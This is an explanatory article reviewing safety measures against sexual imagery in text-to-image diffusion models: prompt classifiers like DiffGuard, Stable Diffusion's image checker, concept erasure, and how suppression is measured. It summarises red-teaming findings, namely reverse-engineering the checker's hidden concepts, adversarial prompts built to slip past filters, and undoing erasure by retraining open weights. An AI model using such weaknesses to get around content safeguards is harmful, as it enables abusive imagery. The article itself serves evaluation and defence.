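# Prompt safety checkers, reinforcement learning and concept erasure against sexual content in text-to-image diffusion models

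## How a prompt becomes an image, and where safety measures act

A text-to-image diffusion model makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture remains. The best-studied example is Stable Diffusion, which the CompVis research group in Munich, the company Stability AI and the data collective LAION released in August 2022 for anyone to download. Its developers trained it on captioned pictures from the web, some of them sexual. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* acknowledges the adult material and warns that using the model in a product requires additional safety mechanisms.

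Researchers have proposed many safety mechanisms against sexual images, which the field usually labels NSFW ("not safe for work"). *DiffGuard* (El Khader, Al Bouzidi and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to flag prompts that look unsafe. Concept erasure changes the model's weights, the hundreds of millions of learned numbers that determine its output, so that the model no longer draws a chosen thing. *ShieldDiff* (Han, Mohamed and Li, 2024) trained the model further with a penalty for nudity. The stage at which a measure acts, between prompt and image, largely determines what it can catch and what drawbacks it has.

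### From words to vectors

Hugging Face maintains a widely used software library for these models. Its introduction, *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022), follows the prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse" from text to image. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pads the list to 77 tokens. A neural network called the text encoder then turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Because the encoder processes the words together, the vector for "horse" also carries some information about the riding and the astronaut.

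The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP has a text half and an image half, and its training pushed the vectors of a picture and a fitting caption close together. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes the design behind Stable Diffusion, in which a text encoder was trained together with the rest of the model. Stable Diffusion's developers instead used CLIP's already trained text half without changing it. The image checker at the end of the process uses CLIP's image half.

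### Removing the noise

Stable Diffusion does most of its computation on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. An autoencoder uses one network to shrink a 512 by 512 pixel picture to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, and another to expand such a grid into a picture. The latent holds 48 times fewer numbers than the picture, which makes the model fast enough for a single ordinary graphics card.

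To train the denoiser, the network at the centre of the model, the developers compressed a captioned picture, added random noise to the latent and had the network predict that noise. The training loss is the average squared error of the prediction:

loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the added noise, zₜ the noisy latent, t the noise level, c the caption's vectors, and ε_θ the denoiser with weights θ. This loss does not distinguish wanted pictures from unwanted ones, so a good noise prediction lowers it whether the picture shows a nude person or a horse.

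The astronaut picture starts as a latent of pure noise. In each round, the denoiser predicts the noise in the latent, and a fixed rule called the scheduler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent. Hugging Face recommends 50 rounds. With 15, the picture keeps its general structure, but the astronaut's suit and the horse have visible faults. After the last round, the decoder, which is the second half of the autoencoder, expands the latent into the finished picture in a single pass.

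The denoiser in Stable Diffusion's first versions is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the latent and then enlarges it, passing details directly from the shrinking stage to the enlarging stage. Newer models may use a diffusion transformer instead, as Hugging Face's *Quickstart* explains. The older design still matters here because safety researchers continue to use it. For example, Han and Li (2026) measured their results in *ForceForget* against Stable Diffusion 1.4.

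### How the prompt reaches the denoiser

The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers. Each of them computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries, Q, come from the latent, with one vector for each region of the emerging picture. The layer multiplies the 77 prompt vectors by one learned matrix to get the keys, K, and by another to get the values, V. For each region, it multiplies the query with each of the 77 keys to get 77 scores. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps them in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into positive weights that add up to one. The region then receives the sum of the 77 values, each multiplied by its weight. In regions where the horse is taking shape, the value for "horse" should have a large weight.

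Editing the key and value matrices therefore changes what the model draws for a given word, and many erasure methods do this (Kim and Qi, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*). The U-Net also contains self-attention layers, where regions of the image exchange information without direct input from the text. A few methods intervene in these layers instead.

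Cross-attention alone gives a rather loose match between prompt and picture. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, described the remedy that Stable Diffusion uses. An earlier method had needed a separate image classifier to push the picture towards its label; theirs needs only the denoiser, which makes two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. In the form now common, the software combines them like this:

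ε̃ = ε_θ(zₜ, ∅) + s · (ε_θ(zₜ, c) − ε_θ(zₜ, ∅))

The first term is the prediction for the empty prompt, ∅, and points towards a plausible picture of anything at all. The difference in brackets isolates what the prompt adds. The guidance scale, s, multiplies that addition, and ε̃ is the noise estimate that goes to the scheduler. At s = 1 the empty prompt cancels out and only the ordinary prediction for the prompt remains. The usual setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. If the denoiser predicts 0.10 at some point of the latent without the prompt and 0.14 with it, the guided value is 0.10 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.40, far beyond either prediction. (Ho and Salimans write the same formula with a weight w, where s = 1 + w.)

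The denoiser can handle an empty prompt because its developers removed the captions from some training examples (10% for version 1.4). A higher guidance scale makes the pictures follow the prompt more closely and look more alike. Guidance exaggerates every part of a prompt, including sexual words, and some safety measures use the same arithmetic in reverse.

### Where a safety measure can act

The earliest safety measure is to remove sexual images from the training data so that the model never learns from them. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) thought this would probably work much better than any filter on the output. However, the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 filtered its training data with LAION's NSFW detector, and Han and colleagues report that the model can still produce sexual images. Data filtering also can't help an existing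 model unless someone retrains it, and CompVis put the computing for Stable Diffusion 1 at 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors.

Once a model is trained, a developer can add a prompt checker, a text classifier that can refuse a prompt before the first denoising step. A refusal takes one pass through the classifier and avoids the 50 rounds of denoising, which is partly why El Khader and colleagues chose to work on text. But the checker classifies only the prompt, which only partly determines the image, since the same prompt gives a different image from every random start.

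A developer can also let the prompt through but alter its vectors before they reach the denoiser, or replace the text encoder with one retrained to map an unsafe prompt close to a harmless one. Kim and Qi see a practical advantage in retraining the encoder because other image models that use CLIP can reuse it, whereas an edited denoiser works only with its own architecture.

Safety measures can also act during the denoising steps. Safe Latent Diffusion, a method from 2023, uses a description of unsafe content to push the latent away from that content during generation, which is guidance with the sign reversed. Below, "steering" refers to changes of this kind to the vectors or the steps. Steering doesn't change the denoiser's weights, so the software has to repeat it for every image.

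Concept erasure and ShieldDiff instead change the denoiser's weights. Most of the extra computation happens before anyone uses the model, and the edited model can run as fast as the original. Many of these methods reduce the training computation with low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced for language models. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 4, this means training 6,144 numbers instead of 589,824. The developer can then add BA into W₀, so that LoRA adds no computation when the model generates images.

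Changing a model's weights to remove sexual content can also affect harmless pictures, because the same weights are used to generate both. Nudity is closely linked to the human body, and Han and Li observe that models tend to get worse at generating people in general after erasure, especially with the strongest methods.

### The image checker that comes with Stable Diffusion

Safety measures can act last on the finished image, and Stable Diffusion's developers placed their safeguard there. They added it to the version for researchers only three days before the public release. The documentation did not explain how the safeguard worked, so Rando and colleagues figured it out from the published code.

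The checker uses CLIP's image encoder to turn the finished picture into a vector. It then computes the cosine similarity between this vector and 17 stored vectors, each representing an unwanted concept. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with a maximum of 1. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image. Three more "special care" vectors represent depictions of children. When a picture comes close to one of these, the checker becomes stricter by lowering the 17 thresholds.

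CLIP places images and text in one common space, so the developers could describe a concept in words, store the vector of those words and compare images with it, without training a new classifier. They published only the vectors and withheld the words, saying they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sex, so the checker does not screen for violence or gore. It stopped none of the violent images in the researchers' trials.

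When screening for sexual content, the checker both misses explicit images and blocks harmless ones. Rando and colleagues asked for a picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blacked out 8 of 15 harmless results. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump near the stored vector for "NSFW", an accident of its training data that no choice of threshold would fully correct.

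Han and colleagues measured the opposite error, nudity that the image checker misses, on three sets of prompts that tend to produce nudity. They used NudeNet, an open detector of exposed body parts, to check the images. With the image checker as the only protection, NudeNet found nothing in 82.06% of images from the sexual prompts of I2P, a standard test set of prompts that tend to give inappropriate images, and in 93.07% of images from a list of NSFW prompts. For prompts from DiffusionDB, a large collection typed by real users, the share was only 57.93%. The two classifiers may disagree about what counts as nudity in some of the remaining images, but that alone is unlikely to explain so many in the DiffusionDB set.

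### Hosted services and open-weight models

On the download page for CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the image checker is in a separate folder from the text encoder, the denoiser and the decoder. Those three components generate images just as well without the checker, so whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

With a hosted service, such as OpenAI's DALL·E or Midjourney, the model stays on the operator's computers, and users reach it only through a website or a programming interface. The operator can therefore check every prompt and every image, tighten those checks quickly, and close the accounts of people who abuse the service. Users cannot remove or inspect these measures, and El Khader and colleagues found no public documentation of how the filters of DALL·E and Midjourney work.

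An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids people to make illegal or harmful content deliberately and requires anyone who redistributes the model to pass on the same restrictions, but it does not technically prevent anyone from generating such content. On a private machine, a separate checker, or a LoRA that comes as a separate file, works only if the user keeps it. A safety change made to the weights themselves is part of the download and cannot simply be switched off, but users may undo it by training the weights further, or they can go back to an older, unedited copy.

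The same model can be available both as a hosted service and as a download. The company DeepInfra hosts Stable Diffusion 1.4, according to its *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, and decides which safety checks to run for its customers. People who download the same weights decide for themselves which checks to run, if any.

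## How the suppression of sexual content is measured

Researchers evaluate a prompt checker like any other classifier, by counting its right and wrong decisions. A model with changed weights generates an image for every prompt, so researchers judge the images instead. They test whether the images still contain nudity, usually with an automatic detector, and whether the model still generates everything else as well as it did before.

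### Right and wrong refusals

Suppose a checker reads 1,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, with these results:

| | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) |
| Harmless prompts | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) |

Precision is the share of refused prompts that were unsafe. Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the checker caught. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low.

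precision = 80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

recall = 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%

F1 = 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 45 + 20) = 71%

The false negative rate is the share of unsafe prompts that get through, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the checker refuses, here 45 of 900, or 5%.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 93.5% in this example, but a checker that accepted everything would reach 90%. Precision also depends on the share of prompts that are unsafe. If only one prompt in 100 were unsafe, the same checker would wrongly refuse 495 harmless prompts for every 80 unsafe ones it caught, and its precision would fall to 14%. Its false positive rate would still be 5%, so that rate better indicates how often ordinary users will have a prompt refused.

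Researchers also have to decide which prompts count as unsafe, and a prompt's wording is a poor guide to the image it produces. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generated 8,015 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 from four sets of prompts. Three people labelled each image, and the majority decided the label. The researchers also rated the prompts with Google's Perspective API, which scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Every prompt in a set from 4chan scored above 0.8, and 15.00% of the resulting images showed nudity. In I2P, only 1.51% of the prompts scored 0.5 or more, yet 15.52% of the images showed nudity. Toxicity includes insults and threats, so the scores were unlikely to track nudity closely. Still, a checker can score well against labels based on the prompts and much worse against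 labels based on the images.

### I2P, NudeNet and the removal rate

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is the usual test for changed models. Its 4,703 prompts come from Lexica, a website that stores generated images with their prompts. They are the first 250 search results for each of 26 words and phrases associated with inappropriate content, with duplicates removed. The set covers hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. Some papers use only the sexual prompts, of which Han and Li count 931.

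Most researchers use NudeNet to detect nudity in the generated images. It gives each body part it finds a label, such as "female breast exposed", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers choose a threshold for the score and decide which labels count as nudity. Many papers then report the total number of body parts detected across all 4,703 images, so a single nude figure can add several to the count.

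Another common measure is the removal rate, which Han and colleagues define as the share of images in which NudeNet finds none of the body parts on their list. Despite its name, it also includes images that would never have shown nudity. Going by the human labels of Chen and colleagues, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 would already have a removal rate of about 84% on the whole of I2P. A removal rate is therefore hard to interpret without the unmodified model's rate for comparison. Han and colleagues don't give one, so it's unclear how much of the image checker's 82.06% on sexual prompts came from blocking and how much from images that were harmless anyway.

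Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with the erasure proportion:

erasure proportion = (unsafe images before − unsafe images after) / unsafe images before

If 20 of 100 images show nudity before a change and 5 do afterwards, the removal rate is 95% but the erasure proportion is 75%. Tests with adversarial prompts often instead use the attack success rate, the share of images in which the unwanted content still appears.

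### Three baselines for the same model

Detection totals differ between papers even for the unmodified model, although every research team can download the same weights and prompts. Han and Li count 810 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, count 646, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, count 209.

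| | Threshold | Total | Feet, belly and armpits | Total without these | Female breasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and Li | 0.6 | 810 | 375 | 435 | 294 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 0.6 | 646 | 342 | 304 | 183 |
| Kim and colleagues | 0.75 | 209 | not counted | 209 | 103 |

The choice of body parts explains most of the gap between the highest and lowest totals. Leaving out feet, bellies and armpits lowers Han and Li's total from 810 to 435, which removes 375 of the 601 detections separating it from Kim and colleagues' total. The stricter threshold of 0.75 presumably explains part of the rest, because raising the threshold on a given set of pictures can only lower the count. It can't explain why Kim and colleagues list 49 detections of male genitalia when each of the other papers lists 10. They also list only 11 male breasts, against 71 and 46, so the two column headings were probably swapped,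 which wouldn't affect the total.

Neither explanation accounts for the gap between 810 and 646. Both papers used a threshold of 0.6 and counted the same eight kinds of body part. Female breasts account for 111 of the 164 missing detections, while the armpit count is 129 in both. Different random seeds would change the pictures and shift all the counts somewhat, but such a large drop in one category looks more like a difference in the detector. Han and Li cite a 2024 version of NudeNet, Kumar and colleagues one from 2022, and Kim and colleagues one from 2019. A different version could plausibly explain the gap, although a citation's year doesn't prove which release was used. Running each release on the same pictures would test this.

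Even rows in the same table may not be comparable. Kumar and colleagues list 838 detections for CA, an erasure method from 2023, which would mean that the method increased nudity. Han and Li count 176 for the same method. The 838 includes 66 feet and 180 bellies, the same numbers that Han and Li report for the unmodified model. The CA row probably comes from a different series of measurements than the 646 in the same table.

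*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.45 and counts any exposed body part above it as nudity. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses 0.6 and nine kinds of body part, again including feet, armpits and belly. These three can dominate the total. *ScaleErasure* (2026) tests an image generator that isn't a diffusion model, and armpits alone make up 485 of the unmodified model's 1,042 detections.

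Counting feet, armpits and bellies also rewards a model for removing content that isn't sexual, such as a barefoot person in a sleeveless shirt. Chen and colleagues treat the loss of these parts as a side effect. They subtract the proportion of these parts erased from the proportion of breasts, genitals and buttocks erased, so a method scores higher when it removes nudity and leaves the rest of the body unchanged.

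Totals from different papers therefore can't be ranked together. Within a paper, the drop from the unmodified model's total is informative if the same people measured both totals in the same way.

### How often the detectors are wrong

Chen and colleagues found that NudeNet matched their human labels for nudity in 81.80% of cases. People had found nudity in only 16.04% of all the images, so labelling every image as free of nudity would have been right in 83.96% of cases. The researchers instead chose a model that answers written questions about an image for their benchmark.

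Many of NudeNet's mistakes are false positives. In *VisualErase* (2026), NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 flagged 36 of 118 images that an edited model had produced under attack. A stricter review, which required recognisable anatomy, found none in any of them. NudeNet had flagged male torsos, covered people, armour, puppets and blur resembling censorship. Han and colleagues inspected the images that NudeNet had flagged after an attack on their own model and judged every one a false positive. In both cases, the developers of the method under test rejected the detections, which improved the method's score. But NudeNet also tends to produce false positives on unedited models.

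*TEA* (2026) tested erasure on FLUX.1-dev, a newer image model, and measured the results with two detectors. Before erasure, NudeNet rated 67.90% of the images from MMA, a set of adversarial prompts, as unsafe. LlavaGuard, a safety classifier that can interpret a whole scene, rated only 11.50% of the same images unsafe for nudity or sexually explicit content. After erasure, the rates were 12.20% and 0.30%. The remaining NudeNet detections shown in the paper were on the shoulders, upper chests and midriffs of clothed people. LlavaGuard may err in the other direction by being too lenient. The choice of detector also affects the relative reduction, which is 82% by NudeNet and 97% by LlavaGuard.

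Some researchers use other models alongside or instead of NudeNet. *CGCE* (2025) adds GPT-4o mini because NudeNet's fixed body-part labels and thresholds may not match human judgement. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) replaces NudeNet as the main measure with a language model that can read images. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) considered the existing measures unreliable and trained a new content detector on real and generated images.

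NudeNet detects only body parts. Researchers also use Q16, a classifier built on CLIP that flags inappropriate images, including violent as well as sexual ones, and they report the share it flags in each I2P category. The baselines for the unmodified model differ here too. On the sexual prompts, Kumar and colleagues report that Q16 flagged 60.2% of images, while Han and Li report 35.6% using a version of Q16 with further training. The categories describe the prompts, and Q16 doesn't indicate why it flagged an image, so a flagged image in the sexual category may be violent and contain no nudity.

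Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) found in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that NudeNet and Q16 often rate meaningless noise as safe. This is technically correct, because noise contains no nudity, but a method that breaks the model can then earn an excellent safety score. Researchers therefore also test the model on ordinary pictures.

### Testing ordinary pictures

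For these tests, researchers usually take captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that people have described in a sentence. The changed model draws a picture for each caption. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, then compares the generated pictures as a group with a reference set, usually real photographs. An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a vector of features, and the software calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the vectors in each set:

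FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the two sets' average features are. The second compares how the features vary within each set, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical sets have a distance of zero, and lower is better.

Baseline FID scores also differ between papers. For unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, Kumar and colleagues report 37.35 on 3,000 captions, Han and Li 19.59 on 6,000, and Kim and colleagues 14.12 on 30,000. Small samples raise FID, which fits this order. However, Han and colleagues report 19.585 on a set also called COCO-30K, so sample size can't be the only cause.

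A higher FID after a change shows that the pictures have moved away from the reference photographs, but they may still look good. Kumar and colleagues' method raised FID from 37.35 to 52.28. They attribute the increase mainly to training on generated images and interpret it as a shift in the kind of picture produced. That interpretation is plausible, but it also favors their method.

The CLIP score measures how well a single picture matches its text. It is the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors, and many papers multiply it by 100. On COCO captions, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.33 in Han and Li's tests and 0.3136 in Kim and colleagues' tests, which is nearly the same result on two scales. Han and colleagues report 26.39, probably because they used another version of CLIP.

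Average scores over thousands of everyday captions can hide serious damage to a model's ability to draw one subject. Kim and colleagues prompted edited models for portraits of a person and checked whether CLIP matched each picture to "person" more closely than to any of 80 unrelated object names. The unmodified model passed in 97% of cases. After nudity erasure with STEREO, it passed in only 11%, and the people in the pictures were barely recognisable. Yet the edited model's scores on COCO suggest only a modest loss of quality, with CLIP score falling from 0.3136 to 0.2907 and FID rising from 14.12 to 17.83.

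### The CLIP score on unsafe prompts

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, so a high score is good on an ordinary caption. On unsafe prompts, some researchers have treated a low score as a success, reasoning that a picture without the requested nudity should match the prompt less well. Han and colleagues show that this can rank a ruined picture above a safe one that keeps the rest of the scene. For one explicit prompt, their model drew such a safe picture and scored 32.34. SafeGen, an earlier method that turns sexual images into a blurred mosaic, destroyed most of the picture and scored 23.98.

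The method SalUn had the lowest average score on I2P's sexual prompts in the comparison, 19.07, against 27.28 for the unmodified model. It removed the nudity but often drew a clothed person unrelated to the prompt. A low score can thus come from a safe picture that lacks only the nudity, a ruined picture or an irrelevant one. A high score is no easier to interpret, because the model may have followed the prompt and drawn the nudity.

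Some evaluations check both whether a picture is safe and whether it fits the prompt. Han and colleagues combine the CLIP score with NudeNet's confidence in a metric called NRLSA. Han and Li ask a model that can interpret images whether the picture is safe, contains no nudity and fits the prompt. Kil and colleagues have a similar model classify each picture as safe, partly unsafe, fully unsafe, or not relevant to the prompt. The last category keeps ruined pictures from counting as safe.

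### Refusals have no picture to score

When a prompt checker refuses a prompt, there is no image, so neither FID nor the CLIP score applies. The black images from Stable Diffusion's image checker pose the same problem. Han and colleagues report a removal rate for the image checker but leave its CLIP and FID cells empty in their results table.

Computing FID for a prompt checker would require an arbitrary choice about how to count refused prompts. If researchers left them out, the remaining images would come from the unmodified model and look as good as before, even if the checker had refused a third of all harmless requests. If they substituted a black image for each refusal, FID would worsen as if the model had drawn those images badly. The removal rate can include refusals, since NudeNet detects nothing in a black image, but a checker that refused every prompt would then score 100%. The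 drawback of a checker is that it can refuse harmless prompts, which the false positive rate measures, but no formula converts that rate into FID.

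## DiffGuard, a classifier that reads the prompt

DiffGuard is a prompt checker for open image models such as Stable Diffusion. El Khader and colleagues, from the French engineering school CentraleSupélec and the defence company Thales, published it in November 2024. They built it mainly because they worried about the misuse of generated images, especially in information warfare, where one side spreads false or demoralising material to influence the other, and because they found the filters that come with open models too weak. The second reason fits the failures of Stable Diffusion's image checker.

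The interest in information warfare may explain why DiffGuard's definition of an unsafe prompt covers more than nudity. One of its test sets includes violent, hateful and political images as well as sexual ones, so DiffGuard's error rates are not for sexual content alone.

The team revised the paper in February 2025. Both versions are 2,890 kilobytes, so the revision probably didn't change the results much.

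### From the prompt to a decision

DiffGuard comes in three sizes, with 67, 82 and 125 million parameters, or learned weights. The smallest builds on DistilBERT, a compact language model that had already learned a lot of general English by filling in missing words. The team then trained it on texts labeled "safe" or "nsfw". Because of the earlier training, the classifier doesn't have to learn from scratch that "nude" and "undressed" are related.

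Software has to clean the prompt before classification. In an early model card, Centrale Supélec Students' *distilbert nsfw text classifier*, the developers describe cleaning the training texts by changing all letters to lower case and removing punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

The classifier splits the cleaned text into tokens and computes two scores, one for each label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For example, scores of 1 for "safe" and 2 for "nsfw" give

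probability of "nsfw" = e² / (e¹ + e²) = 0.73

The checker picks the more probable of two labels, so it refuses any prompt it rates as more than 50% likely to be unsafe. An operator can reduce refusals by requiring a higher probability, but will then miss more unsafe prompts.

When El Khader and colleagues skipped the text cleaning, DiffGuard's false positive rates were 45% and 52%, which would make it useless to most operators. This is probably because the classifier was trained on cleaned text, which had no capital letters, commas or stop words. In a newer model card for the small version, Al Bouzidi, El Khader and colleagues warn that users need to clean their text. However, the card's sample code loads the classifier without the cleaning function, which is in a separate demonstration program. Someone who copies only the sample code could end up with a much worse checker than the one in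 the paper.

Removing stop words can also change the meaning of a prompt. Many standard stop-word lists include "no" and "not", so "a portrait, not nude" becomes "portrait nude".

DiffGuard interprets the prompt with its own network rather than the text encoder that guides the image, so an operator can put it in front of any image model without changing that model. But the two networks may interpret the same words differently, and the image depends only on the text encoder's interpretation. Two other prompt checkers, Latent Guard and GuardT2I, use the image model's own text encoder.

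El Khader and colleagues also tried a zero-shot variant, which estimates how well a text fits a label, such as "violence", without any training examples for that label. Someone can add a new category just by writing its name. They tried thresholds of 0.8 and 0.95 for the minimum score needed to assign a label. The threshold matters more here than in ordinary classification, because the scores haven't been fitted to examples of the task.

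### What the labels describe

The team collected 8.8 million texts from six sources and kept about 250,000, of which 60% were safe. Because they kept less than 3% of the texts, their selection shaped the classifier about as much as the choice of sources did. According to Al Bouzidi and colleagues, many of the texts describe images and scenes, which suits a checker for image prompts.

The newer model card gives a total of 190,000 texts, but its counts of 117,000 safe and 63,000 unsafe texts add up to only 180,000. The unsafe count is probably a typo for 73,000, which would give the right total and make 62% of the texts safe. The error rates in the card's training log imply the same share. The early card also gives a total of 190,000 but splits it into 100,000 safe and 90,000 unsafe texts, so the developers either replaced many texts or changed many labels between the two versions.

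The labels are a bigger concern. One source of DiffGuard's training data is LAION's collection of web pictures and captions, which has a label for unsafe pairs. *DataComp* (2023), a project that built a similar collection, explains that LAION's classifier produced these labels from CLIP's vectors for the pictures. The labels in DiffGuard's training data therefore probably describe the pictures, but DiffGuard receives only the captions. If a nude photograph has the caption "Summer at the lake", its label would train DiffGuard to classify a harmless phrase as unsafe. LAION's classifier also mislabels some pictures. It classified 96.1% of pictures correctly in DataComp's test.

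Other labels in the training data mark rude comments, which aren't requests for images. An insult need not be sexual, and a request for an explicit picture can be polite. In Chen and colleagues' tests, toxicity scores predicted nudity poorly. DataComp's developers had the same problem when they filtered their captions with Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments, and still noticed unsafe captions after choosing a strict threshold.

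These labels probably make DiffGuard both refuse harmless prompts and miss sexual ones. Rude comments can teach it to refuse a prompt for its tone, and explicit pictures with bland captions can teach it to refuse bland prompts. Neither kind of example helps it much in recognizing a politely worded sexual prompt. Measuring the size of the effect would require retraining the same classifier on labels that describe image prompts.

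### How the training favours refusals

El Khader and colleagues trained DiffGuard with a weighted loss, which makes some errors count for more than others. For a classifier with two labels, the usual form is

loss = −w₁ · y · log p − w₀ · (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

Here y is 1 for an unsafe text and 0 for a safe one, and p is the classifier's probability that the text is unsafe. For any text, one of the two terms is zero. The loss is 1.61 times w₁ if the classifier gives an unsafe text a probability of 0.2, and 1.61 times w₀ if it gives a safe text a probability of 0.8. Raising w₁ above w₀ therefore makes the classifier more likely to label a text unsafe, and can also compensate for having fewer unsafe texts than safe ones.

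The developers expressed a further preference when they chose which version of the small model to publish. During three passes through the training data, they saved the model at regular intervals and measured each saved version on texts it hadn't trained on. They then picked the one with the highest F-beta score for β = 1.6:

F_β = (1 + β²) · precision · recall / (β² · precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is the ordinary F1 score. With β = 1.6, recall counts more than precision, so a model that catches more unsafe texts can score higher even if it refuses more safe ones.

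In Al Bouzidi and colleagues' training log, the selected version had a higher false positive rate than the version saved just before it (1.88% against 1.15%) and slightly lower accuracy, but a lower false negative rate (1.99% against 3.02%). It looks like a sensible choice for data where almost four texts in ten are unsafe, since it misses about a third fewer unsafe texts.

But very few operators receive that many unsafe prompts. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 prompts are unsafe. The winning version would catch about 10 more of the 1,000 unsafe prompts than the version before it, but it would also refuse about 720 more harmless ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an unsafe image does, and an operator should decide based on the share of unsafe prompts in its own traffic rather than in a training set.

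### Tests on adversarial prompts

An error rate of 2% on held-out texts from the same six sources doesn't show how the checker handles texts from elsewhere. El Khader and colleagues therefore also tested DiffGuard on adversarial prompts, which people or programs create to get past safety measures.

The first of these tests used 600 prompts, expanded from a set in SneakyPrompt, a research project on attacks against image filters. DiffGuard did well for adversarial prompts, wrongly refusing 3.9% of the harmless ones and missing 3.8% of the unsafe ones.

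The test is also small, possibly smaller than the paper states. El Khader and colleagues report using 400 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. With 200 unsafe prompts, each miss adds half a percentage point, so the false negative rate could be 3.5% or 4.0% but not the reported 3.8%. Their rates fit a set of about 176 safe and 184 unsafe prompts much better. In that case, 3.9% means about seven safe prompts were wrongly refused, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 8% given random variation alone.

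Another weakness is that Llama 3, a language model from Meta, wrote the harmless prompts. Real users misspell words, pile up style keywords, name artists and ask for medical drawings, swimwear and classical sculpture. A language model asked to write a few hundred safe prompts is likely to avoid borderline subjects, where a checker makes most of its wrong refusals, so the 3.9% is probably lower than the rate in ordinary use.

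The second test used adversarial prompts from MMA-Diffusion, another research project on attacks, and again used harmless prompts from Llama 3. It covers a different kind of attack but adds little evidence about how often DiffGuard refuses harmless prompts. El Khader and colleagues report nearly the same false positive rates in two of their results tables, so both tables probably use the same harmless prompts.

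The adversarial prompts also predate DiffGuard, so their makers were targeting other filters. The tests show that these prompts mostly fail against DiffGuard. They don't show how well it would resist someone who downloaded it and tested prompts on it privately, which anyone can do because it is publicly available.

### The 14% improvement

El Khader and colleagues state in their abstract that DiffGuard surpasses the best existing filters by over 14%. The number comes from their third test, on data from *Unsafe Diffusion* (2023), a project that measured how often image models produce unsafe pictures. DiffGuard's recall there was 0.95, and the best rival's was 0.83, which is a difference of 12 percentage points and a relative gain of 14%. The improvement is larger when measured by missed cases, because DiffGuard missed 5% of unsafe cases and the rival missed 17%, a reduction of about 70%.

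A more basic problem with the comparison is that the rivals judged images while DiffGuard judged prompts. The data from *Unsafe Diffusion* shows why this matters. The researchers classed the prompts from 4chan, Lexica and sentence templates as harmful and those from COCO captions as harmless. But when they labelled 800 randomly chosen images generated from the prompts, 580 were safe.

A prompt from a harmful set can thus easily produce a safe picture. If the test cases are labelled by prompt, an image checker that correctly allows such a picture is marked wrong. If they are labelled by picture, DiffGuard has to predict the result of a random process from the words alone, which would make a recall of 0.95 more impressive. Either way, the two kinds of checker are doing different tasks. The comparison also doesn't show whether DiffGuard is better than another prompt checker.

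The result is weaker still for sexual content, because only 48 of the 220 unsafe images in *Unsafe Diffusion* are sexually explicit. The rest are violent, disturbing, hateful or political, and some belong to several categories. A checker with a recall of 0.95 on the whole set would miss 11 cases. If all 11 were sexual, its recall on sexual content would be only 77%.

El Khader and colleagues report inconsistent results for DiffGuard. Its F1 score is 0.94 in the headline comparison, but the best F1 score on the same data is 0.92 in their ablation, a series of tests in which researchers change one part of a system at a time to see how much it contributes. The ablation table should include the headline version, or at least a version that scores as well. The gap is small and could come from a different training run, a different threshold or a mistake. The lower score is safer to rely on because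 the ablation shows how the result depends on the system's parts.

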